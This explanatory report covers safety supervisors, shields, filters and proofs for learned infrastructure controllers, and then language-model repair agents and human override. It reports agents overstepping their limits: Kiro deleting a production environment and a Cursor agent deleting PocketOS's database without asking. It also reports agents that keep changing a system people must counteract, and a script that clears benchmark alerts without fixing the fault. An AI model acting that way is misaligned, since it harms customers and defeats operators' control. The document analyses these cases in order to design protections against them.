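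Simulation is easier to adapt to an outage, because engineers only have to update the simulator's settings, not recalculate the whole safe set. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that errors in the model and the measurements matter more as the prediction gets longer. A simulation that calculates the state once a minute can also miss a brief violation between two calculations.

### Switching back, and false alarms

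Suppose the monitor in the cooling plant returns control to the learned controller as soon as the air drops below 27 °C. The learned controller may then turn the chiller off, which warms the air and triggers the backup again. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out equipment. A latched monitor avoids it by leaving the backup in control until the system meets a separate condition, such as the air falling to 24 °C.

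The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014, latches in this way. Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The advanced controller was a human, so the rescue is good evidence for supervisors but provides little evidence about learned controllers.

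The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out what counts as unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these flights, they decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds remaining.

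An infrastructure operator faces a similar choice about how readily a monitor should switch to a backup. Switching a cooling plant too early wastes some energy, so frequent false alarms may be acceptable. On a power grid, however, an unnecessary switch can disconnect customers.

### Shields and safety filters

Simplex replaces the learned controller's action completely. A shield removes forbidden actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. A safety filter changes the chosen action only as much as needed to make it safe.

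Suppose a service has 20 units of spare capacity, the supervisor's rule allows at most 5 to be removed in the next step, and the learned controller tries to remove 12. A Simplex monitor rejects that action and applies the backup controller's action instead, which might be to remove nothing. If the options are 0, 4, 8 and 12, a shield blocks 8 and 12, and the learned controller probably chooses 4. A safety filter reduces the 12 to 5.

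A shield needs a list of actions, so it suits decisions such as which power line to disconnect. BCOOLER's check of predicted sensor readings, described in the first section, works similarly, but its predictions come from learned networks, without proof that they are correct. Researchers also use shields during training to stop a policy from doing damage through trial and error. A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocked, so removing the shield afterwards could be dangerous.

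A safety filter suits continuous actions such as a valve opening or an amount of capacity. It finds the action u that minimises

(u − u_requested)²

among all the actions that meet the safety condition. Its output changes smoothly as the system approaches a limit, which avoids chatter. The price, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is a more complex calculation that generally needs more computing power.

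### A barrier condition for spare capacity

Many safety filters use a barrier condition, which limits how fast a system may approach its limit. In discrete steps it is

h[t+1] ≥ (1 − γ)·h[t]

Here h is the margin that remains before the limit, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of it that the system may use up in one step. If the condition holds at every step, then

h[t] ≥ (1 − γ)ᵗ·h[0]

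so a margin that starts positive can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

Let h be a service's spare capacity, its capacity minus its load. With a capacity of 100, a load of 80 and γ = 0.25, h is 20. At least 15 must remain after the next step, so the controller may remove at most 5 units of capacity. In this example the filter works like the caps in the previous section, but its cap shrinks as h shrinks.

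If an outage cuts the capacity to 85, only 5 units are spare, and the controller may remove at most 1.25. If the filter keeps using the old figure of 100, it still permits 5. The table shows what happens if the learned controller removes as much as the filter permits at every step.

| Step | Spare capacity with correct filter | Spare capacity calculated by outdated filter | Real spare capacity with outdated filter |
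|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11.3 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 8.4 | −6.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.3 | −8.7 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −13.0 |

The outdated filter applies its condition correctly and still leaves the service almost 15 units short. The real margin is always 15 units below the calculated one, so the shortage approaches 15 units as the calculated margin approaches zero. The proof is still valid for a service with a capacity of 100, but this service no longer has that capacity.

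A correct filter can also leave the controller with no permissible action. The condition limits the sum of the capacity the controller removes and the increase in load. After the outage, with 5 units spare, that sum may be at most 1.25. If load rises by 3, the service has to gain at least 1.75 units of capacity in the same step. If new servers take several minutes to start, no available action meets the condition, so engineers must specify a fallback in advance, such as refusing some requests.

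Delay causes a further problem. If the filter's readings are d steps old and the controller removes the permitted maximum, the spare capacity follows

h[t+1] = h[t] − γ·h[t−d]

which is the equation from the section on gain and delay, with γ as the gain. A service that starts with a steady 20 units spare, γ = 0.25 and a delay of two steps ends up 2.8 units short before it recovers. Lowering γ to 0.14 prevents this, as does subtracting removals that the controller has already ordered from the reading.

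### Bounds on a network's output

Engineers can also try to prove something about the learned controller itself. The simplest result is a bound on its output. The two-unit network from the section on guarantees was

u = 3·ReLU(x − 1) − 5·ReLU(x − 4)

For faults x between 0 and 10, the first term lies between 0 and 27 and the second between 0 and 30, so the correction must lie between −30 and 27. This bound is correct but far wider than the actual range of −3 to 9, because it combines the largest value of one term with the smallest value of the other, and no single fault produces both.

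A verification program can narrow the bound by splitting the range of faults. For faults below 4, the second unit is off and the correction runs from 0 to 9. For faults above 4, both units are on, the formula becomes 17 − 2x, and the correction falls from 9 to −3. One split gives the exact answer here, but splitting takes much more computation as inputs are added. Halving the range of each of 20 sensor readings produces more than a million pieces.

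As with the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a proof about the neural network alone does not show that the whole system is safe. The proof must also cover the system the controller acts on.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that keeps falling as a system approaches its target. If engineers can find one and prove that it falls from every state in some region, the system settles from anywhere in that region. For a controller with gain k and no delay, the squared error works:

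e[t+1]² = (1 − k)²·e[t]²

The squared error falls at each step whenever k is between 0 and 2, the same limit that the earlier formula gave for no delay. With k = 1.2, it drops to 4 per cent of its previous value at each step. If an outage splits the grid in half and doubles k to 2.4, the squared error nearly doubles at each step.

Most systems need a less obvious function. Hobbs and colleagues give one for a mass on a damped spring, with x as its distance from the target and v as its speed:

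V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

The squared distance alone would not work, because it rises whenever the mass is moving away from the target. Under the equations of motion, x changes at the rate v and v changes at the rate −x − v, so V changes at the rate −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at the target.

A Lyapunov function can also supply the safe set for a Simplex monitor. Suppose x and v must both stay between −1 and 1. Every state where V is at most 1 lies within these limits, and since V can only fall, the mass never leaves that region. But the region covers only about 69 per cent of the permitted states, so a monitor that relies on it will sometimes switch to the backup when there is no danger.

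Nadeem and colleagues used this kind of proof for the model-based controller they compared with a learned one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the available controls can stabilise the grid. Such a controller could serve as the trusted backup for a learned one, although the researchers did not test that combination.

Nadeem and colleagues also cite learned controllers for voltage, frequency and power converters whose designers built Lyapunov conditions into the training. This gives the learned controller itself a stability guarantee. However, much of the research on learned grid control leaves out the equations for power flow between buses or uses simplified generator models, so a proof for the simplified grid may not hold for the real one.

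People may be unable to write down a suitable function for a large system. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, says that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She suggests training a second neural network to act as the Lyapunov function. Finding such a function can take a lot of computation, but a small, trusted program can check it with much less. A function that passes the check can be trusted even though it came from a learned system.

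### Closed-loop reachability

Reachability analysis calculates every state the system could be in after each step. If none of these states is unsafe, the controller is safe for those steps. But small overestimates at each step can accumulate.

Suppose a controller halves the error at each step, and a disturbance then adds or subtracts up to 1. If the error starts between −4 and 4, it stays within 3 after one step, 2.5 after two and 2.25 after three. Now suppose a program calculates limits on the error by working out the range of possible corrections, −2 to 2, and combining it with the range of errors without tracking which correction belongs to which error. The program has to allow for a wrong correction that raises an error of 4 to 6, and a disturbance that then raises it to 7. The calculated limit grows to 11.5 after two steps and 18.25 after three, although the real system is settling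 down.

Accurate tools avoid this by tracking how the correction depends on the state, which takes more computation with every additional sensor, neuron and time step. This added computation helps explain the limits that Akinwande and colleagues reported for the best existing tools.

### Supervisors in tests

Supervising a learned controller is easier than verifying it with a full proof, because a supervisor only has to judge the current state. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tested a Simplex supervisor for path-following mobile robots with a learned controller trained by imitating examples. The supervisor kept the system safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and its decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

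The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average. Safety depends on this worst case, since the calculation may be hardest during an outage. The slowest decision still used less than a tenth of the time between control actions. These figures come from a path-following robot, and a grid with thousands of components would need a much larger calculation.

The shielded grid controller described in the section on unfamiliar outages is an example closer to infrastructure. Its shield did not visibly reduce performance on the larger transmission grid. But on the other unfamiliar grid, the shield intervened only about twice in 3,800 steps, which is far too few to estimate how often it would miss a dangerous action.

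Crenshaw applied Simplex to a laboratory testbed of small cars that had been colliding because a camera system misjudged their positions. With the new design, the system reported positions correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also reported a confidence level for each position, so other software could stop a car whose location was uncertain. This fallback depends on stopping being safe, as it usually is for cars.

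### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to provide proofs for AI in physical infrastructure. Under the plan Dalrymple described in June 2025, experts would turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations. An AI system would then produce a controller for a particular grid and a proof that the controller meets the requirements. A separate program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

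ARIA has since moved the programme's focus to tools and cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team to develop the machine learning had become much less valuable. He would probably have selected none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into software for writing and checking proofs.

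A second reason was political. The original plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through systems that verify its outputs. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

ARIA will not go ahead with a planned second round of funding for physical applications, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end, and a few may get extensions. ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. It opened a further call on 4 September 2026, with a first deadline of 31 October, according to the funding page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. The call is for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then try to break that software.

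Some of this work could still help infrastructure. Dalrymple's leading idea in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and water systems now use instead of dedicated wires. It could keep an attacker from sending false commands, but verifying the firewall would not prove that the controller's own corrections are safe.

Grid balancing is still a possible demonstration. Ammann also describes a future application that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup, as in the Simplex arrangement, and certifies all three together. She leaves open whether a new funding round for applications will follow in 2027. The programme ends that December, so any proof for a working grid controller may have to come from researchers who adopt its tools later.

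### When an outage invalidates the model

Every guarantee in this section depends on a model of the system, and an outage can make the model wrong when the guarantee matters most. In the cooling example, the monitor worked because the air warmed by one degree a minute. Suppose a larger failure doubles that rate. At 25.5 °C the monitor predicts 26.5 °C for the next check and does nothing. The next reading is 27.5 °C, the chiller starts, and the air reaches 37.5 °C before it begins to cool.

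In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) acknowledge this weakness in the original design. Simplex handles software faults well, but physical damage can change the system so much that the old safe set no longer applies. They add a second monitor that compares the system's behaviour with the model's prediction. If the difference grows too large, the backup takes over, even if the system is still inside the safe set.

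Detecting the difference takes time, because the monitor smooths its estimate to filter out rapid fluctuations. Suppose the service that lost 15 units of capacity has such a monitor, and its estimate of the missing capacity closes half of the remaining gap at each step, reaching 7.5 units after one step and 11.25 after two. With a threshold of 10, the monitor switches after two steps, when the service is 3.75 units short. A threshold of 5 would make it switch after one step, just as the spare capacity reached zero, but would also cause more false alarms.

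The proof for this design holds only if engineers know in advance how far damage can change the system, failures do not follow one another too quickly, and no sensor or actuator fails. Major outages can violate all three conditions. The large trips in Spain came seconds apart, and when a power station disconnects, the controller loses an actuator.

A filter can protect against an undetected loss by assuming from the start that the largest expected loss has already happened. If the service might lose 15 units without the filter detecting it, engineers can subtract 15 from the spare capacity before applying the barrier condition. The outdated filter then permits 1.25 units instead of 5 at the first step, and the shortage never develops. However, the service has to keep at least 15 units idle on ordinary days, about 19 per cent of its load.

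### When the backup no longer fits

A backup can fail for the same reason as the model. In the earlier example of a grid that split in half, a controller that was stable on the intact grid produced growing swings after the split. If that controller is the trusted backup, switching to it makes the situation worse, even though the monitor is working as designed.

To stay stable after the split, the backup needs a gain below 0.31 on the intact grid, instead of the 0.4 in that example. If the same fault also doubles the delay from two steps to four, the gain has to be below about 0.17. Such a controller corrects slowly, so the monitor must switch to it earlier, which restricts the learned controller more.

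Wang and colleagues and Jäger and colleagues both reduce this problem by preparing several backups. Jäger and colleagues' supervisor switches between them depending on conditions, which enlarges the region where the learned controller can operate. For a grid, engineers might prepare one backup for the intact network and others for the most likely ways it could split. The supervisor would then have to choose the right one during an outage, using measurements the outage may have disrupted.

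Sometimes the supervisor has to switch off. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation reading could make it pull the aircraft into the ground. This rule is reasonable when a pilot can take over. A learned controller would lose its protection when its supervisor shut down, so engineers also need to decide who or what takes control then.

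### When switching off causes the outage

A Simplex backup needs a safe state to aim for. A car can stop and a helicopter can land, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, so its backup might hold it in a circle. A power grid is more like the aeroplane because it has to match supply and demand at every moment, so a backup that stopped controlling it would not keep it safe.

Engineers also have to decide whose safety the backup protects. Disconnecting a solar plant protects the plant, but in Spain such disconnections raised the voltage, which led to more disconnections. Shutting down an overheating server hall protects the servers but causes an outage for their users. In both cases, a proof that the equipment stays within its limits can be correct without showing that the people who depend on the service are protected.

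Supervisors at separate sites can also switch at the same time. Suppose 50 sites each have a 10 MW battery run by a learned controller, and a monitor that stops the battery when the grid frequency looks abnormal. If all 50 batteries are discharging at full power when a fault disturbs the frequency, the monitors stop them all and the grid loses 500 MW within moments. Each site's switch has worked, much as each data centre's transfer to backup power did in Virginia.

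Engineers could set the monitors to switch at different times, or have the backups reduce output gradually. Either way, the proof would have to cover all 50 sites together with the grid, which brings back the size problem that supervisors were meant to avoid. Operators often keep a person as the last backup for cases that no proof covers, which works only if that person can understand the situation and act in time.

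## Repair agents and human override

Human backup matters especially for language-model repair agents because they can issue any command their permissions allow, and engineers have no formula that predicts what each command will do to a large service. A supervisor for a cooling plant, by contrast, may only have to judge one number, such as a valve opening.

### How a repair agent works

A repair agent's loop starts with an alert, for example that 5 per cent of payments in an online shop are failing. The agent looks for a cause by running read-only commands to inspect logs, measurements and settings. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 90 problems in live test systems. The agents ran about 19 to 28 of these commands before first changing anything. If the logs show that the failures began with a software update, the agent reverts the update and measures the failure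 rate again. If payments still fail, it looks for another cause.

A repair agent operates in a feedback loop, but its actions are discrete. Unlike a proportional controller, which halves its correction when the error halves, a repair agent can take as large an action for a small fault as for a large one.

If a fault makes 1 per cent of requests fail and a restart stops all requests for one minute, the restart causes as many failed requests as 100 minutes of the fault. It is therefore worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise last longer than that. Some actions, such as deleting data that has no backup, are also irreversible.

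The final check can mislead the agent if it measures the wrong thing. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that just kept restarting programs could clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

### The Kiro and PocketOS deletions

In December 2025 a disruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Landymore, in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, summarises the newspaper's account, which relies on four unnamed sources. Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The disruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that the engineers had not obtained the second approval such changes normally need.

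Amazon replied that user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have done the same. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

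An AWS employee also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", although its statement to the newspaper had blamed user error "in both instances".

The two accounts of the December disruption are easier to reconcile because Amazon's published reply does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent selected it from the available commands. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon's argument does not show that an engineer would have done so.

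The second case comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a post on 25 April 2026 that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds and left no usable backup (IBTimes UK, *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*). Systems were down for more than 30 hours. The agent had apparently been trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials without asking first.

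This rests on Crane's account and on an explanation the agent produced afterwards. The explanation is weak evidence because a language model can generate a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason led to it. Other developers pointed out that user error may have contributed.

If Crane's account is right, the response was far out of proportion to the fault, as in an overcorrection. The comparison is harder for Kiro because neither side has described the issue the engineers wanted to fix.

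Neither deletion was an overshoot, because no measured quantity passed its target and no delay led the agent to repeat a correction. A smaller gain would not have helped, because the agent needed to take a different action, not a weaker version of the same one. There is also no evidence of a cascade. Amazon says no other AWS service failed, and PocketOS's customers lost service because they relied on the missing database, not because its loss overloaded other equipment. The most direct protection in both cases would have been withholding permission to delete or keeping a backup that the agent could not access with its credentials.

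### AI's part in the US outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, outages hit JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Microsoft's email service and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within about a week. Many people online blamed AI agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collects the organisations' separate explanations. Chase blamed an internal software bug. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment, and United cited only a technology problem. Microsoft attributed its outage to a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. Microsoft's outage resembles the overloads at AWS and GitHub because traffic overwhelmed the servers during recovery.

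Walker found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. The week had the most problem reports in a year, nearly 6 million, but the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, fewer than the typical five.

The best-supported role for AI is indirect. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to patch them, and some patches break working systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the banking outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. This claim comes from a senator's staff, not a technical investigation, and the Chase explanation that Walker reports mentions a bug but no patch. Neither article identifies a repair agent or a learned controller as the cause of any of the outages.

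### How well repair agents perform in tests

In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents repaired between 40 and 79 per cent of failures, depending on the agent, the model and how much unrelated disturbance the researchers added. Agents fixed the failure in 68 to 89 per cent of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22 to 62 per cent after a wrong one. Repairs followed a wrong diagnosis either because a standard remedy happened to work or because the agent detected that the failure persisted and tried something else.

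The agents did worse on metastable failures. One problem recreated a retry storm in a hotel-booking program that received 3,000 requests a second, gave up on each after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times. A brief processor slowdown then overloaded it. Across the metastable problems, agents reliably found the fault in the application, but none also identified the resource shortage that combined with it, which may lead them to make the wrong repair.

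*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test. A repair must keep the service working for three minutes of fresh traffic, survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, preserve protected data, and stay within the permitted scope. An agent therefore fails if it ends an overload by deleting customers' queued messages.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a running service for 90 minutes. About 60 faults arrive during the first hour, with up to 11 active at once.

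| Benchmark | Conditions | Highest repair rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SREGym* | 90 problems, one at a time | 78.5% |
| *Incident-Arena* | 20 problems, with checks for safety and durability | 64.3% |
| *SRE-Marathon* | About 60 overlapping faults | 2.4% |

The last figure is for a set of hand-written rules, and the best language-model agent repaired 2.3 per cent. Most of the agents' actions targeted a service with a live fault but applied a remedy that did not fix it. The rates were low partly because each fault disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes whether or not an agent had repaired it, and because the two language models were not the most capable available. In easier runs with five faults that lasted until the end, one of the same agents repaired half of them.

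Tian and colleagues also measured whether agents did harm by comparing the amount of traffic that failed or arrived late with the amount in a run where nobody intervened. In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, users were worse off with the agent than without it. The worst agent increased failed or late traffic by about 50 per cent, but the same agent with a different model reduced it by 6.5 per cent.

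Small differences in this measure can arise by chance. One agent never changed the system, yet its results were 1 and 7 per cent better than the run without intervention. The hand-written rules made results 11 per cent worse, which is not a much larger difference. The 50 per cent increase is more likely to reflect real harm, although it comes from one run on each of three applications.

Fu and colleagues cite a benchmark for database repairs in which human administrators safely fixed 93.4 per cent of problems and the best automated method fixed 17.9 per cent. They also cite a study in which 39.5 to 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

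Results from real operations look better but are harder to check. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, lists an agent that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time to find a cause by 25.8 per cent. Another operator reported 7.1 per cent "agent-induced errors" after more than a year, but the review does not explain what counted as an error or how serious the errors were. Every production result in the review comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently replicated any of them.

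### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed a repair agent that reverses its own unsuccessful changes. It scores the severity of a failure as

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service commitments and L the number of unhealthy servers. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers that engineers choose. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, a failure with four alerts, three broken commitments and one unhealthy server scores 15.

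Before acting, the agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the score again. If the score has risen, a separate undo program reverses the changes, starting with the most recent. In one example, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. The score rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo program restores the old version and the score returns to 15.

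The agent also refuses any command it cannot reverse, or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. A rule like this might have saved PocketOS's database.

On two benchmarks, the design repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents using the same models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3). Clark and colleagues later tested it with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its repair rate was 78.5 per cent, the highest in their study, and they credited undo and retry for this result. When they added unrelated disturbances, the rate fell to 61.1 per cent.

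Chen and colleagues prove that a failed repair never leaves the score higher than it was at the start. But the proof does not cover the states in between, and in the example customers would have experienced the rise to 30. It also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo is exact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is difficult in practice when an action affects an application's own data or an outside system.

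Undoing a repair agent's action may not undo its effects when a service is vulnerable to metastable failure. Suppose an agent removes some of the service's servers and puts them back a minute later. The settings are the same as before, but the temporary loss of capacity may have started a retry storm that continues after the servers return. Restoring the earlier state would also require clearing the queue of requests that built up.

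The score can lead the agent to reverse a helpful repair even when undo works. Suppose an outage is getting worse and the score would rise from 15 to 25 without any action. A repair that holds it to 18 has helped, but the agent follows the rule and reverses it because 18 is more than 15. The agent can also reverse a helpful repair if it recalculates the score before the repair has taken effect.

### When agents make an incident worse

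Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects a serious incident of this kind. His *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) responds to Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents should answer alerts first and call a person only when they cannot solve the problem. Tane founded a company built on this idea. Hochstein thinks the approach will often work. It can only work, though, if the agents have permission to act without approval.

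In one scenario, repair agents eventually encounter a complex fault they cannot fix. They do not detect this and keep trying, and each attempt changes the system further. People join only after several failed repairs, and have to understand the original fault, the agents' changes and the agents themselves. They may even have to counteract agents that are still changing the system.

Hochstein offers this as a prediction and does not cite a case in which it has happened. The benchmark results make parts of it plausible. In *SREGym*, the STRATUS agent averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, about twice the 1.88 it averaged after a correct one. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, makes a broader forecast that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but the source is a press release, not a study.

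One remedy is to make the agent stop. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) describes a system that classifies data for privacy rules, not one that repairs outages, but a repair agent could use one feature of its controller. As problems become more severe, the controller moves from maintaining to conserving and then to pausing, and it can move back when conditions improve. If a systemic fault repeats, it enters a diagnosing state that it cannot leave by itself, where the loop halts and a person takes over.

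It is hard to decide how many failed repairs to allow before stopping an agent. Stopping after two attempts would have interrupted many of the STRATUS runs that began with a wrong diagnosis. But in tests without added disturbances, the agent eventually repaired 61.5 per cent of those failures, so an early stop would also have prevented some successful repairs. Stopping works better if the agent first undoes its own changes, because it then hands over something closer to the original fault, rather than that fault plus its changes.

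### Whether people can act in time

The time available for human override varies from seconds to hours. The Iberian grid collapsed about half a minute after the Granada trip, and Virginia's data centres had dropped most of their load 16 seconds after the first voltage dip. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Engineers at AWS and GitHub had hours to intervene, and their interventions ended the overloads.

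GitHub's outage of 17 August 2026 gives a rough idea of human response time. The company opened an incident on its status page 12 minutes after the first errors, though some engineers may have started work earlier. An agent that makes one change every two minutes could make six changes in that time. If each has an illustrative 10 per cent chance of making the outage worse, the chance that at least one does so is

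1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47 per cent

assuming that the attempts are independent. Requiring approval before every change removes this risk but delays the first repair by as long as a person takes to respond.

People can control a cascade that lasts seconds only in advance, by deciding what the controller may do and installing automatic supervisors and rate limits. When an overload lasts hours, a person can usually approve each major change, since the few minutes this takes are a small part of the outage. Human control is harder to arrange for events that last minutes. The 2011 blackout in the American Southwest took 11 minutes, which is long enough for an operator to act but perhaps not to understand what is happening.

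### Approval by habit and lost practice

A reviewer may approve a harmful repair even when they have time to stop it. Suppose an agent proposes 200 repairs and one is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Spending five minutes on each proposal would take almost 17 hours, and nearly all of that time would go to harmless repairs, so the reviewer's attention would probably fade.

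The patching rush of November 2026 shows the same pressure. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A cybersecurity specialist at the National Cybersecurity Alliance said staff do not always have time to test every update fully. The second approval Amazon now requires could weaken in the same way if engineers have to give it too often.

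An operator can require fewer approvals and make each review more useful. If only 5 per cent of an agent's repairs are irreversible, and it can carry out the rest under an undo rule, the reviewer in the example sees 10 proposals instead of 200. The agent should also show what else each proposed repair would affect, since Shah says reviewers lack this information.

Engineers get less practice as agents take over routine repairs. Suppose ten engineers each handle ten incidents a year. If agents resolve 95% of those incidents, each engineer handles one every two years on average. The remaining incidents are also likely to be the hardest, because the agents have failed to fix them. Operators can compensate by having staff repair simulated faults or handle some easy incidents without the agents, but this takes up some of the time the agents were meant to save.

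Aviation has more experience with this kind of handover. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Automation sometimes counteracted or overruled the crew's attempts to recover. It also hid faults in other automation by compensating for them, until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Control then passed to the crew late and abruptly, and they did not always know which functions they now controlled.

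A cooling plant could surprise its staff in the same way. Suppose a filter slowly clogs and the controller speeds up the fans to keep the temperature steady. Staff who watch only the temperature see nothing wrong until the fans reach full speed, and then they take over a plant with no spare airflow. The aviation cases cannot show how often automation fails, because the researchers studied only flights where something had gone wrong. The cases also concern aircraft automation in general, so applying them to repair agents is an inference.

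### Switching off a controller

An off switch stops new corrections but not the ones already under way. The unstable controller from the section on gain and delay, with a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two steps, turns a shortage of 10 into a surplus of 6 by step 4. If an operator switches it off then, before it orders another correction, two earlier corrections still arrive. The surplus grows to 14 and then to 15.6, where it stays because no controller is running to remove it. If the operator had left the controller on, the surplus would have disappeared by step 8, but there would have been a shortage of 21.5 by step 10.

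An operator who stops a learned controller also has to replace it, and the replacement has to start from the equipment's current state. If the learned controller is holding a cooling valve at 80 per cent and the written rules that replace it start at 50 per cent, the switch suddenly reduces cooling. Engineers can avoid this by setting the replacement's first output to the valve's current position.

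A plant can come to depend on a learned controller over years. Suppose its written rules need 20 per cent spare cooling capacity, but the controller runs it safely with 5 per cent. The owner then uses the freed capacity to add more servers. Going back to the written rules is no longer safe, even though the off switch still works. Regular tests of the fallback at full load would reveal this before an emergency.

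To stop a repair agent, the operator must also withdraw its credentials and cancel any commands in progress. Otherwise, a scheduled job or a second copy of the agent may continue to make changes, as in Hochstein's scenario. Switching off all automation at once can remove useful protection, as it did when AWS disabled automatic failover in October 2025.

### Official guidance and law

In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, not to let language models make those decisions, and to include failsafes so that an AI failure does not stop critical operations. They warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run a plant manually. The guidance is voluntary and does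 not specify how quickly a person must be able to take over.

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 14, providers must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. Providers must also enable the people overseeing the system to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Operators must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

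These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply to critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027.

Many of the controllers described here may fall outside these duties. A recital in the Act as adopted in 2024 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. A controller that balances a grid in normal operation, or an agent that restarts failed software, may not fit that description, even though its failure could cause an outage.

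The Act's requirement that covered systems stop in a safe state will be hardest to meet on a power grid, where the operator would need a tested replacement ready to take over as soon as someone presses the stop button.
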